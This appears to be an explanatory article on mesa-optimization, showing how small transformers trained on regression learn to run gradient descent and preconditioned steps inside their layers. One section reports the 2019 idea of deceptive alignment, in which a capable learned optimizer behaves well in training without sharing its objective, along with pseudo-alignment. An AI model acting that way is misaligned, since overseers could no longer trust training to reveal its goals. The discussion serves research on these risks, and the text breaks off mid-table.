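# Optimizers that form inside trained transformers, analysed with numerical optimization theory

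## What an optimizer inside a trained network is

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in current language models. Since 2022, researchers have found that small transformers trained only to predict missing or upcoming values in sequences of numbers can learn to carry out a numerical method. For each input, such a network fits a simple model to the data in that input, by gradient descent or something close to it, and bases its prediction on the fit. A learned procedure of this sort is called an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, and the ordinary training that sets the network's weights is called outer training. The theory of numerical optimization, which studies how fast iterative methods approach a minimum, can help analyse inner optimizers because methods that reach the same answer often take different steps to get there. Most of the firm results come from small transformers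 trained on regression problems, and how far they apply to language models is much less settled.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs French words with English ones, "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", and stops after "chien". A large language model continues with "dog". In-context learning is awkward to study with language tasks like this one because the model may have already learned French during outer training. The prompt would then only indicate which known task to perform, and the model would learn nothing new from it.

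A transformer turns each piece of its input, called a token, into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing an update from the current vectors and adding it to them. A token's vector at any depth is therefore its starting value plus all the updates so far. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token separately.

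An attention layer computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token j, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token i, which gives one score per token. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer adds the correspondingly weighted sum of the values, after a final matrix multiplication, to token j. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights:

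eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · qⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the vector of token j and P is the final matrix. A full layer runs several such units, called heads, in parallel and adds their outputs. Linear attention omits the softmax, so its sum can be regrouped as (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qⱼ, a matrix built from the prompt and applied to the query. That matrix acts as a set of temporary weights, and with suitable parameters a single linear attention layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent. Theorists like linear attention because they can write out its whole computation, but standard language models keep the softmax.

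### The regression test

Garg and colleagues avoided the problem with French by making up the tasks. For each training prompt, they drew a new random weight vector w, which defines a linear function f(x) = w·x. They then drew inputs x₁, x₂, and so on, and computed the outputs yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The prompt lists these pairs and ends with a query, an input whose output the network has to predict. Inputs and weight vectors had 20 dimensions and came from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. The network was a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 family with 9.5 million parameters. The team trained it from scratch on 500,000 batches of 64 prompts, with no text, to reduce the squared error of its predictions at every position in the prompt.

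The transformer is compared with least squares, which picks the weight vector with the smallest total squared error on the examples (and the shortest such vector if there are several). No method can beat least squares on this problem. With 20 examples for 20 unknowns, it recovers w exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. Fewer than 20 examples determine only the part of w that lies in the directions they cover, and the network's predictions tracked that part closely.

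Memorization cannot account for this. The network was trained on about 32 million weight vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that picking the best of them for each new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2. Another network they trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors reached a similarly low error, though the best of those vectors would give an error of about 0.5. So the network has learned some general procedure for linear regression. It is still unclear which one, because a direct matrix solution and a long run of gradient descent would give the same outputs.

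Later researchers have varied the test in ways that affect what one can conclude. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) mostly used 10 examples in 10 dimensions, put each pair (x, y) into a single token, scored only the final query, and began with networks made only of linear attention. Those networks are far easier to analyse than the one Garg and colleagues trained, but they are less like a language model.

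### Two meanings of "mesa-optimizer"

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which was written three years before the regression experiments and with rather different systems in mind. "Mesa" is from a Greek word for "below" and serves as the opposite of "meta". In the paper, a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The elements might be outputs, plans, strategies or policies. When a training process, itself an optimizer, produces a network that meets this description, the network is a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the algorithm the network runs, not to a smaller agent inside it.

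On this definition, behaviour alone never shows whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. The search was done by the person who designed it. Similarly, training has optimized image classifiers for accuracy, but most of them do not generally optimize anything when they run. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective, which the system uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its behaviour. Even an object that runs no search, such as a brick, has a behavioural objective, though a trivial one.

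They also argued that training on varied tasks would favour mesa-optimizers, and sketched a small model of why. Suppose training can apply a total of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidate solutions, and that the environment has N different instances, each of which needs its own solution. Building a network that can do x bits of optimization by itself at run time costs f(x) of the budget. What remains gets spread over all N instances, so each instance receives

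(P − f(x))/N + x

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so it is better to build an optimizer once and run it on each instance. The authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The regression test is close to the model's extreme case, though, because almost every prompt poses a new problem. We should therefore expect networks trained on that test to do most of the work at run time.

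The transformer papers use the word more loosely. von Oswald and colleagues apply it to networks that "learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass", the forward pass being one run of the network from input to output. A follow-up by an overlapping team, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next observation from simulated dynamical systems, and chose the name to stress that the mechanism is "acquired through training, as opposed to being inherent to the model". They write the mesa-objective as a squared error over the observations so far:

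L(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

Here sₜ is the observation at time t and Φ is a matrix that predicts each observation from the one before. Φ exists only in the network's activations, for one sequence, and the network's weights do not change.

These networks fit the search part of the 2019 definition tolerably well, but they fit the part about explicit representation badly. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through a space of parameters, and a network that improves a matrix Φ layer by layer does the same on a small scale. However, a layer can apply the formula for the gradient of a squared error without any part of the network storing that error as something to evaluate or replace with another goal. If that requirement is read loosely enough, any program optimizes something. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research,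 Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and the paper's own definition "very mechanistic".

Gradient descent inside a regression transformer therefore shows that outer training can produce an optimizer that nobody designed. It is weak evidence about the systems that worried Hubinger and colleagues, which search through plans and act on the result, because fitting a line to forty points involves no planning.

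### Why the inner objective matters

Outer training selects a network by its score on the training data, so any inner objective that yields a good score there will pass. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the risk with an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate expertly to the red objects. They call such a system pseudo-aligned. This can be worse than plain failure because the system is still skilled in the new setting but uses that skill to pursue the wrong goal.

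The inner alignment problem is to make the inner objective match the loss used in outer training. Outer alignment is the separate problem of making that loss match what the designers want. Hubinger and colleagues also worried that an unintended optimizer might take extreme actions, and that a sufficiently capable one might behave well in training without sharing the training objective, which they named deceptive alignment. They wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

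Regression transformers are harmless, but their outer and inner objectives differ in a way that can be written down. The outer loss is the error on the query, averaged over all training prompts. The inner objective, if the gradient descent account is right, is the error on the examples in the current prompt. Reducing one normally reduces the other, but if an example in the prompt has a false y, fitting the examples better can make the answer to the query worse.

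In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out that people use in-context learning to direct language models, build agents and get around safeguards, so predicting a deployed model's behaviour requires understanding how in-context learning works. In September 2024 they considered it an open question whether mesa-optimization explains in-context learning in language models. The main rival explanation was that the models use a collection of pattern-matching rules closely tied to the training data. They noted that researchers disagreed about which algorithm a transformer implements even for linear regression. That disagreement is partly about speed, so understanding it requires some numerical optimization.

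### Gradient descent and its speed

Take N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a candidate weight vector w. The squared-error loss, and its gradient with respect to w, are

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = (1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the other way: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Starting from w = 0 with η = 1, the first step gives w = (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, the average of the inputs, each weighted by its output. Garg and colleagues included this average among their baselines, though they did not describe it as a gradient step. Their 12-layer transformer did far better, so it does more than take one such step.

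The number of steps an optimizer needs depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For least squares it equals XᵀX/N, where X is the data matrix with one input per row, so it depends only on the inputs. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Away from the minimum, the loss rises steeply along directions with large eigenvalues and slowly along those with small ones. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Some authors quote the condition number of X instead, and κ is the square of that, so data stretched tenfold in one direction give κ = 100. Even when a prompt's inputs are drawn from an even distribution, κ is above 1, because 40 random points never cover 20 dimensions quite evenly.

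If w* is the minimum, the gradient equals H(w − w*), and each step multiplies the error w − w* by the matrix I − ηH. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) explains that the part of the error along a direction of curvature λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step, independently of the other parts. It shrinks only if ηλ lies between 0 and 2. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, which is then much too small for the flattest direction. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some curvatures are zero and gradient descent never moves along those directions. If it starts from zero, it ends at the shortest vector that fits the examples, which is the solution Garg's network approximated when it had fewer than 20 examples.

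Suppose a loss has just two curvatures, 1 and 100. Any step size of 0.02 or more fails to converge. A step size of 0.01 removes the error in the steep direction at a stroke, since 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0, but in the flat direction it leaves 99 percent of the error each time, and a millionfold reduction takes 1,375 steps. The best fixed choice balances the two directions. d'Aspremont, Scieur and Taylor (2021), in *Acceleration Methods*, derive it for the general case: with largest curvature L and smallest curvature μ, the best fixed step size is 2/(L + μ), and each step multiplies the error by at most

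(κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

Here the step size is 2/101 and the factor is 99/101. The error in the flat direction shrinks by that factor at every step, and the error in the steep direction shrinks equally fast but changes sign each time, because the step overshoots the minimum in that direction. Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(101/99) ≈ 690.8 steps, so 691. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls by a factor of a million in 346 steps. For large κ, the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, so at κ = 10,000 it would be about 69,000.

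If each layer of a 12-layer network performed one gradient descent step that multiplied the error by 99/101, the network would remove only about a fifth of the error. A transformer that does well on badly conditioned prompts must therefore either use a better method than gradient descent with a fixed step size or take many steps per layer.

A preconditioner can reduce the number of steps by evening out the curvature. It is a matrix M that multiplies the gradient before the step, w ← w − M∇L(w). In the example, dividing the steep component of the gradient by 25 leaves effective curvatures of 1 and 4, and the step count drops from 691 to 28. Dividing it by 100 makes both curvatures equal to 1, and a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum. In general, the perfect preconditioner is the inverse of the Hessian, H⁻¹, because multiplying the gradient H(w − w*) by H⁻¹ gives w − w*, the error to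 subtract. But H⁻¹ is hard to obtain, because H changes with the inputs in every prompt and inverting it takes most of the computation needed to solve the regression problem directly.

Another way is to vary the step size. The figure of 691 steps holds for the best *fixed* step size. If the curvatures are exactly 1 and 100, a step of size 0.01 followed by one of size 1 reaches the minimum, since each removes one part of the error completely. In realistic problems the curvatures are spread over a range, and we usually know only its ends. *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (2026) traces the best schedule for quadratic losses back to Young, who took the step sizes from the roots of a Chebyshev polynomial. With this schedule, the number of steps grows with √κ instead of κ. The paper also recounts that momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, eventually multiplies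 the error by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per step with fixed settings. At κ = 100 that factor is 9/11, and at that rate a millionfold reduction takes about 69 steps.

All of these iterative methods converge linearly, except in special cases that reach the exact solution in a finite number of steps. In linear convergence, each step eventually multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor, and so adds about the same number of correct digits. The name refers to the straight line that the error traces on a logarithmic plot (Chizat, 2020, *Optimization with gradient methods*), not to linear attention or linear functions. In quadratic convergence, once the error is small, each step roughly squares it and so doubles the number of correct digits.

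A simple case is finding 1/a using only multiplication and subtraction. The method starts from a guess z and repeats z ← z(2 − az), which squares the relative error 1 − az at each step. If the first guess is poor, with a relative error of 0.9, the next seven errors are 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.034, 0.0012 and 0.0000014, and the eighth is about two parts in a trillion. The Newton–Schulz iteration applies the same rule to matrices, with H in place of a, to compute the perfect preconditioner H⁻¹ using only multiplication and subtraction. Its error falls slowly for the first few steps and then very quickly, unlike the steady decline of gradient descent.

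## How one attention layer performs one gradient step

Outer training fixes a transformer's weights, so a network that fits a model to its prompt has to do so by changing something else. von Oswald and colleagues pointed out that, for squared error, it can change the targets. Suppose a linear model has the weight vector w₀ and takes one gradient step of size η on N examples. The step changes the weights by

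Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The model's error on example i is then (w₀ + Δw)·xᵢ − yᵢ, which is the same number as

w₀·xᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ)

Subtracting Δw·xᵢ from each target while leaving the weights at w₀ therefore produces the same errors, and the same loss, as updating the weights by Δw. A transformer layer can do this subtraction because the tokens contain the targets, and every layer modifies the tokens.

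### The construction

The amount to subtract from the target in token j is

Δw·xⱼ = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ)

Linear attention computes sums of this form because it weights each value by the dot product of a key and a query. Von Oswald and colleagues gave matrices that make the two sums equal when each token holds an input and its output, eⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ). In the table, I is the identity matrix and a semicolon starts a new row of blocks.

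| Matrix | Entries | Effect on a token (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Key and query | (I 0; 0 0) | keeps the input: (x, 0) |
| Value | (0 0; w₀ᵀ −1) | computes the error: (0, w₀·x − y) |
| Projection P | (η/N) I | scales by the step size |

With these matrices, the layer leaves xⱼ unchanged and turns yⱼ into yⱼ − Δw·xⱼ. The query token has no known output, so its last entry starts at −w₀·x, which is zero if w₀ is zero. The layer turns that entry into −(w₀ + Δw)·x, and multiplying the result by −1 gives the updated model's prediction. Only the examples supply keys and values, so the query is not used as a training example.

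For example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on the line y = 2x. At a starting weight of 0, the gradient is ½[(0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2] = −5, so one step with a step size of 0.2 raises the weight to 1. The prediction for a query of 3 is then 1 · 3 = 3, while the correct value is 6.

In the attention layer, the keys are 1 and 2, the values are −2 and −4, the query is 3, and P multiplies by 0.2/2 = 0.1. The last entry of the query token becomes

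0 + 0.1 × [(−2)(1 × 3) + (−4)(2 × 3)] = −3

Changing the sign gives 3, as before. The layer also changes the examples' targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the residuals (target minus prediction) for a weight of 1. A second identical layer would start from these residuals and move the prediction to 4.5, the same value that a second gradient step would give. Stacking K such layers gives K steps of gradient descent.

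Akyürek and colleagues published a different construction at about the same time, which needs several layers, including MLPs, to perform a single step. The single-layer construction is easier to look for in a trained network, though its weights are not unique. The weights affect the output only through two matrix products, the projection times the value matrix and the key matrix times the query matrix, so doubling one product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged.

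### What a trained layer does

A construction shows what a layer could compute, but outer training might find something else. von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression tasks, each with 10 examples in 10 input dimensions. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step from zero weights, choosing the step size that gave the lowest average loss on 10,000 training tasks.

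On 10,000 validation tasks, the two methods had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. The team also compared sensitivities, meaning how the prediction changes as each coordinate of the query changes. A linear model's sensitivities are its weights, so this also compares the models that the two methods fit. The two weight vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

The agreement is more informative because one gradient step is a poor method for these tasks. The best single step removes only about half of the expected squared error, whereas least squares would solve every task exactly. Many algorithms could explain a trained layer that solved the tasks perfectly, but few would make the same errors as one gradient step.

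The researchers also compared the weights, because two methods can produce similar outputs by different means. Once they rescaled the trained matrices to remove the ambiguity described above, the match with the construction was visible by eye. They then averaged the trained and constructed weights entry by entry, and the resulting layer had the same loss as both, whereas averaging two networks that work in unrelated ways usually produces one that performs badly.

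They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Without scaling, both the layer and the matching gradient step diverged quickly. The best step size for a single step can be too large to repeat, because it overshoots too far in the steepest directions. When they scaled both updates by 0.75, the two losses fell steadily and together over 50 repetitions.

Later proofs explain why training ends up there. According to *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), the lowest outer loss that a one-layer linear attention network can reach on noisy linear regression is that of one gradient step, provided the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. With unequal variances, the best layer takes a preconditioned step instead. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*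 (2025) gives the best step size for n examples in d dimensions when the network has to answer without writing out intermediate results:

η = n/(n + d + 1)

With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, this is 40/61, or about 0.66, and the step leaves 21/61 of the squared error, about a third. The 12-layer network that Garg and colleagues trained left less than a thousandth. So one layer's worth of gradient descent is a small part of what a full transformer does on this test.

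### How a network builds its own training set

The construction needs each input and its output in the same token. In text and most regression experiments, they arrive in separate tokens, so they must be joined before the gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one attention layer can do this if the tokens include positional information. The layer uses this information to locate each token's neighbour and copy the neighbour's content into unused entries of the token's vector.

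One experiment tested whether training finds this solution by giving a two-layer attention network alternating input and output tokens. The network reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train as a single layer given ready-made pairs. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output for each token became highly sensitive to the next token and to no other. This suggests that the first layer joins each input to its output and the second takes the gradient step. Attempts with linear attention in the first layer failed, so the experiment used softmax there. Softmax can put nearly all its weight on one token, as copying requires.

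In a follow-up, von Oswald and colleagues found the same mechanism in more standard networks, which had seven softmax attention layers, MLPs and normalization. These networks received the observations of a dynamical system one per token. The team trained linear probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a network's activations, on the output of the first attention layer. At position 50, a probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly, but earlier observations were much harder to recover. Consistent with this, the first layer's attention weights, averaged over 2,048 sequences, were almost entirely on the current token and the one before it.

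When the observations showed only part of the system's state, one previous observation was no longer enough for a good prediction. Networks trained on these partial observations kept about four earlier observations in each token. The binding therefore adapts to the inputs the regression needs.

The pairs also determine the inner objective. A single linear attention layer trained on sequences of ready-made pairs carried out one gradient step on that objective almost exactly. The match was perfect when the step could start from learned weights instead of zero.

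To test the division of labour in the seven-layer networks, the team replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. Replacing any layer from the second onwards barely changed the loss when there were enough input dimensions, but the replacement failed for the first layer. This fits a first layer that performs a sharp copying operation and later layers that behave like linear attention.

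The first step is also the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that interpretability researchers had already found in language models. In an induction head, the first layer copies each token's predecessor into it. The second layer looks for earlier places where the predecessor matches the current token, and copies what came next. After "A B … A" it predicts "B". The second halves of the two mechanisms differ. For vectors, von Oswald and colleagues write the induction head's prediction as a weighted average of past observations, with weights

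softmax(β sᵢ·sₜ)

where sₜ is the current observation, sᵢ an earlier one whose successor enters the average, and β a large number that concentrates the weight on the closest match. That is nearest-neighbour lookup. In many dimensions, close matches become rare, and the error of this method grew with dimension in the team's comparison even though the amount of data per dimension stayed the same. The error of regularized least squares hardly changed.

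Finding pairs in an early layer is weak evidence for gradient descent in the later ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a network that predicts sequences of discrete states. Its first attention layer joins each state with the previous one, and its second attends to the positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The network then predicts the next state by counting how often each transition has occurred, not by gradient descent.

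Binding can also build the wrong training set. Von Oswald and colleagues gave ordinary regression prompts to networks trained on dynamical systems, which join every neighbouring pair and so also treat each output as an input that predicts the next, unrelated input. For the two points in the example above, the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4 yields the correct pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the spurious pair (2, 2). Least squares on all three gives a weight of 14/9, about 1.56, instead of 2. The networks' error rose briefly at first, then fell with more examples, but less than it should have. The overlapping pairs caused the rise, not the optimizer, since least squares fitted to the same pairs showed it too.

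### Nonlinear functions

In networks with only linear attention, the prediction is linear in the query input, however many layers they have. If the true function is y = x² and the inputs are symmetric around zero, the best such predictor is a constant. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) proves more generally that, for Gaussian inputs and any fixed target function, no depth of linear attention beats the best linear predictor. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* proves that even when a single layer is trained on nonlinear targets, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression.

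An MLP placed before the attention layer removes the limit. If it replaces x with a vector of features m(x), the attention layer takes its gradient step on a model that is linear in the features. For y = x², a single feature x² is enough. Starting from zero weights, the prediction after one step is

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where k(xᵢ, x) = m(xᵢ)·m(x)

The function k is a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs, and this kind of regression is called kernel regression. von Oswald and colleagues tested the idea on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, giving the models 10 points from each wave. They compared a trained model made of an MLP and an attention layer with an MLP whose last layer took an explicit gradient step on the 10 points, and which they had trained to make that step work as well as possible. The two models' curves nearly matched, both before and after the step.

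Sun and colleagues worked out how many features such a network needs. A quadratic function of d variables has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, including the linear terms and the constant, so it has 15 for d = 4. They used a feed-forward layer that multiplies pairs of linear functions of the input and can therefore compute every product xᵢxⱼ. If the token vectors have enough dimensions for all the features, one such layer followed by linear attention performs a gradient step on the full quadratic regression. If they have too few, and the coefficients have variance 1, the expected squared error is at least the number of missing features, whatever feed-forward layer is used. With 12 dimensions for 15 features, for example, the error is at least 3.

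Adding layers gets around this limit. Each layer can compute a different subset of the features and update only the corresponding weights, a method called block-coordinate descent. With this method, 2d + 1 dimensions provably suffice for a quadratic. In the paper's experiments, deeper networks of width 12 learned quadratics with 15 coefficients, and more layers gave lower error. Another experiment, on cubic functions of four variables, compared a normal 10-layer network with one whose feed-forward layers could read only the original inputs. The restricted network could not build a cubic term by multiplying a quadratic feature by another input, and it did much worse. This supports the claim that the feed-forward layers supply the features, but does not by itself show that the attention layers then follow block-coordinate descent.

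### Softmax attention

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head, unlike linear attention, could not match a gradient step on linear regression, while two heads came much closer. For small scores, the exponential of a score is roughly 1 plus the score. The gradient step needs only the score, so the 1 adds an unwanted offset, which a second head can subtract.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, showed in detail how training arrives at this arrangement. They trained single-layer softmax networks from random initial weights on prompts of 40 noisy examples in 5 dimensions. With two heads, one ended up favouring examples similar to the query and the other those pointing away from it, with equal and opposite strengths. Write γ for the factor that multiplies the scores and μ for the factor that multiplies the output. The prediction is then

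μ [Σᵢ yᵢ softmax(γ xᵢ·x)ᵢ − Σᵢ yᵢ softmax(−γ xᵢ·x)ᵢ] ≈ (2μγ/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x

where x̄ is the average input and the approximation holds for small γ. The right-hand side is one gradient step of size 2μγ on inputs with their average removed. Their analysis predicts a step size of about 0.88 for this setting, and the trained values, roughly 0.13 for γ and 3.5 for μ, give 0.91. Networks with four heads learned the same predictor by sharing the two roles among the heads, sometimes leaving one head unused. With only one head, γ was four times larger, the approximation no longer applied, and the layer acted as a less accurate kernel regression.

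On nonlinear problems, the exponential is useful in itself. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied classification. They placed five random prototypes on a unit sphere, labelled each example with its nearest prototype, and trained a single attention layer on prompts of 100 labelled examples. For vectors of length 1, the widely used Gaussian kernel of width σ satisfies

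exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/2σ²) = e^(−1/σ²) exp(xᵢ·x/σ²)

so the exponentials in softmax attention are, up to a constant, a Gaussian kernel. The layer's output matches one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, in the feature space of that kernel. Training sets the width. The denominator of the softmax acts as a step size that changes with the prompt and is smaller when many examples lie close to the query.

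In five dimensions, trained softmax layers agreed closely with this formula in loss, confidence and probability of the correct class across 512 prompts. Linear attention layers instead matched an ordinary gradient step, and in a two-dimensional illustration they did poorly on classes that occupied a small region. Further tests removed the advantages of softmax one at a time. A kernel step with a well-chosen width but a constant step size was about as accurate as the softmax layer, but its confidence was less well adjusted to the difficulty of the prompt. With a fixed, poorly chosen width, the adaptive step size helped little. A minority of trained networks instead attended to the examples farthest from the query and ruled out their labels.

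The term "gradient descent" describes softmax attention less precisely than linear attention. A gradient step fits one model to the examples, and that model answers every query. When the step size depends on the query, the layer in effect fits a different model for each query. A single softmax head can also be described without gradients, as a standard kernel smoother that averages the known outputs, weighted by similarity. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged this overlap even for linear attention starting from zero weights. They argued that the gradient view is useful only in deeper networks, where later layers work on the errors that earlier ones leave.

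### When outer training provably finds the step

The outer loss is not convex in the attention weights, so training may not reach a good solution even if one exists. For a single linear attention layer trained on linear regression, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) shows that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to the lowest possible outer loss from suitable initial weights. If the inputs have equal variance in every direction, the trained layer closely resembles the construction above. For logistic regression, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that training converges to a normalized gradient step, more slowly in higher dimensions. But that training uses a gradient descent procedure as the teacher, so the result is weaker evidence of what a network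 would find when trained only to predict labels.

Sequence prediction is harder to analyse because each observation depends on the last. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses sequences that start from a random vector x₁ and follow xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ. W is a diagonal matrix that rotates each coordinate in the complex plane, and a new W is drawn for each sequence. The network is one linear attention layer whose tokens already contain the previous observation, and its initial weights have the same block pattern as the construction. Under these assumptions, gradient flow provably converges to a layer that performs one gradient step from zero weights if the coordinates of x₁ are independent, with mean zero and finite moments, as in the Gaussian case.

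But when x₁ is Gaussian, the step's predictions average only one fifth of the true values, however long the sequences are, because one step size has to serve coordinates of different sizes. A coordinate of size r has curvature r², so it needs a step size of 1/r². Outer training minimizes squared error, which large coordinates dominate, and for long sequences it converges to a step size equal to the average of r⁴ divided by the average of r⁶. For a Gaussian of variance σ², that is 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²), a fifth of what a coordinate of typical size needs. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this figure in five-dimensional simulations, including runs with ordinary random initial weights. If x₁ has a single nonzero coordinate, always of the same size, one step size is right for every sequence and the layer's predictions converge to the true values.

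More training cannot fix this kind of failure. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves a related limit for a one-dimensional dynamical system. Even the best single layer of linear attention has an error that does not shrink to zero as the sequence grows.

Zheng and colleagues also examined a case outside their condition, in which every sequence starts from a vector of ones. Gradient flow still reaches the one-step solution if the off-diagonal entries of the two relevant weight matrices stay at zero throughout training. They proved that without this constraint, the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent. In simulations, both matrices developed nonzero off-diagonal entries around a strong diagonal, so the layer performed roughly a gradient step with a learned preconditioner.

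## Learned preconditioning within and across layers

A single step size works poorly when the data vary more in some directions than in others, so the layers in the last simulations above learned a preconditioner. A transformer can store in its weights a fixed preconditioning matrix that suits the average prompt, or it can compute a correction from each prompt's inputs. Small linear attention networks trained on regression learn to do both.

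### A matrix stored in the weights

For a single linear attention layer, theory gives the best fixed matrix exactly. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, considered prompts of n noiseless examples with Gaussian inputs. The inputs have covariance matrix S, whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along d perpendicular directions, and the true weight vector is equally likely to point anywhere. They proved that the outer loss is lowest when the layer takes one gradient step from zero weights and multiplies it by a matrix A. This matrix has the same perpendicular directions as S, and its eigenvalues are

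1 / [((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ]

For very long prompts this approaches 1/λᵢ, so A approaches the inverse of the covariance. That would be the perfect preconditioner if every prompt had the Hessian S. But a prompt's Hessian H comes from n random examples and equals S only on average. The layer's weights are fixed before the prompt arrives, so the best it can do along each direction is to divide the average of H by the average of H². For Gaussian inputs, these averages are λᵢ and

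((n + 1)/n) λᵢ² + (1/n) λᵢ Σₖ λₖ

and their ratio is the formula above. The first term in the formula's denominator is the variance itself, raised slightly because n examples measure it imprecisely. The second adds the same amount in every direction. It comes mostly from chance correlations between directions, which make the gradient along one direction depend partly on the weights along the others. Ahn and colleagues describe this term as a regularizer, since it shortens the step most when examples are few and the total variance is high.

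For two directions with variances 4 and 1, and prompts of 10 examples, the eigenvalues of A are 1/4.9 ≈ 0.20 and 1/1.6 ≈ 0.63, whereas those of the plain inverse are 0.25 and 1. The regularizer therefore shortens the step much more along the direction with less variance. By direct calculation, the step with A leaves 22 percent of the expected squared error, compared with 28 percent for the best step without a preconditioner and 30 percent for the plain inverse. With so few examples, inverting the covariance exactly is worse than not preconditioning at all. If all variances equal 1, the formula reduces to the step size n/(n + d + 1) given earlier.

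The matrix depends on the distribution of the training prompts and is the same for every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the matrix may be a poor choice, or even harmful, if the covariance changes later.

### Several layers: global minima and critical points

With more layers, the outer loss becomes a complicated polynomial in the weights, and the proven results are weaker. Ahn and colleagues first restricted the weights so that each layer leaves the inputs unchanged. Such a network with L layers takes L gradient steps, each preconditioned by its own fixed matrix. They proved that, for two layers with symmetric matrices and inputs of equal variance, some global minimizer has diagonal matrices, which give each coordinate its own step size.

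For deeper networks, they assumed that the true weight vectors have covariance S⁻¹, which is equivalent to an equal-variance problem with stretched and rotated inputs. They showed that among networks in which every layer's matrix is a multiple of S⁻¹, there are some where the gradient of the outer loss is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof does not establish that the gradient ever reaches exactly zero, which is the condition for a critical point. The loss can have several critical points, and each may be a minimum or a saddle, from which some changes to the network's weights would still lower the loss.

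Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* that for looped networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly, the global minimum itself uses a matrix close to S⁻¹. Their theorem requires extremely long prompts, with about 41 million examples for two loops and five dimensions.

| Linear attention network | Main assumptions | Proved |
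|---|---|---|
| One layer | Gaussian inputs with any covariance | Global minimizer: one preconditioned step |
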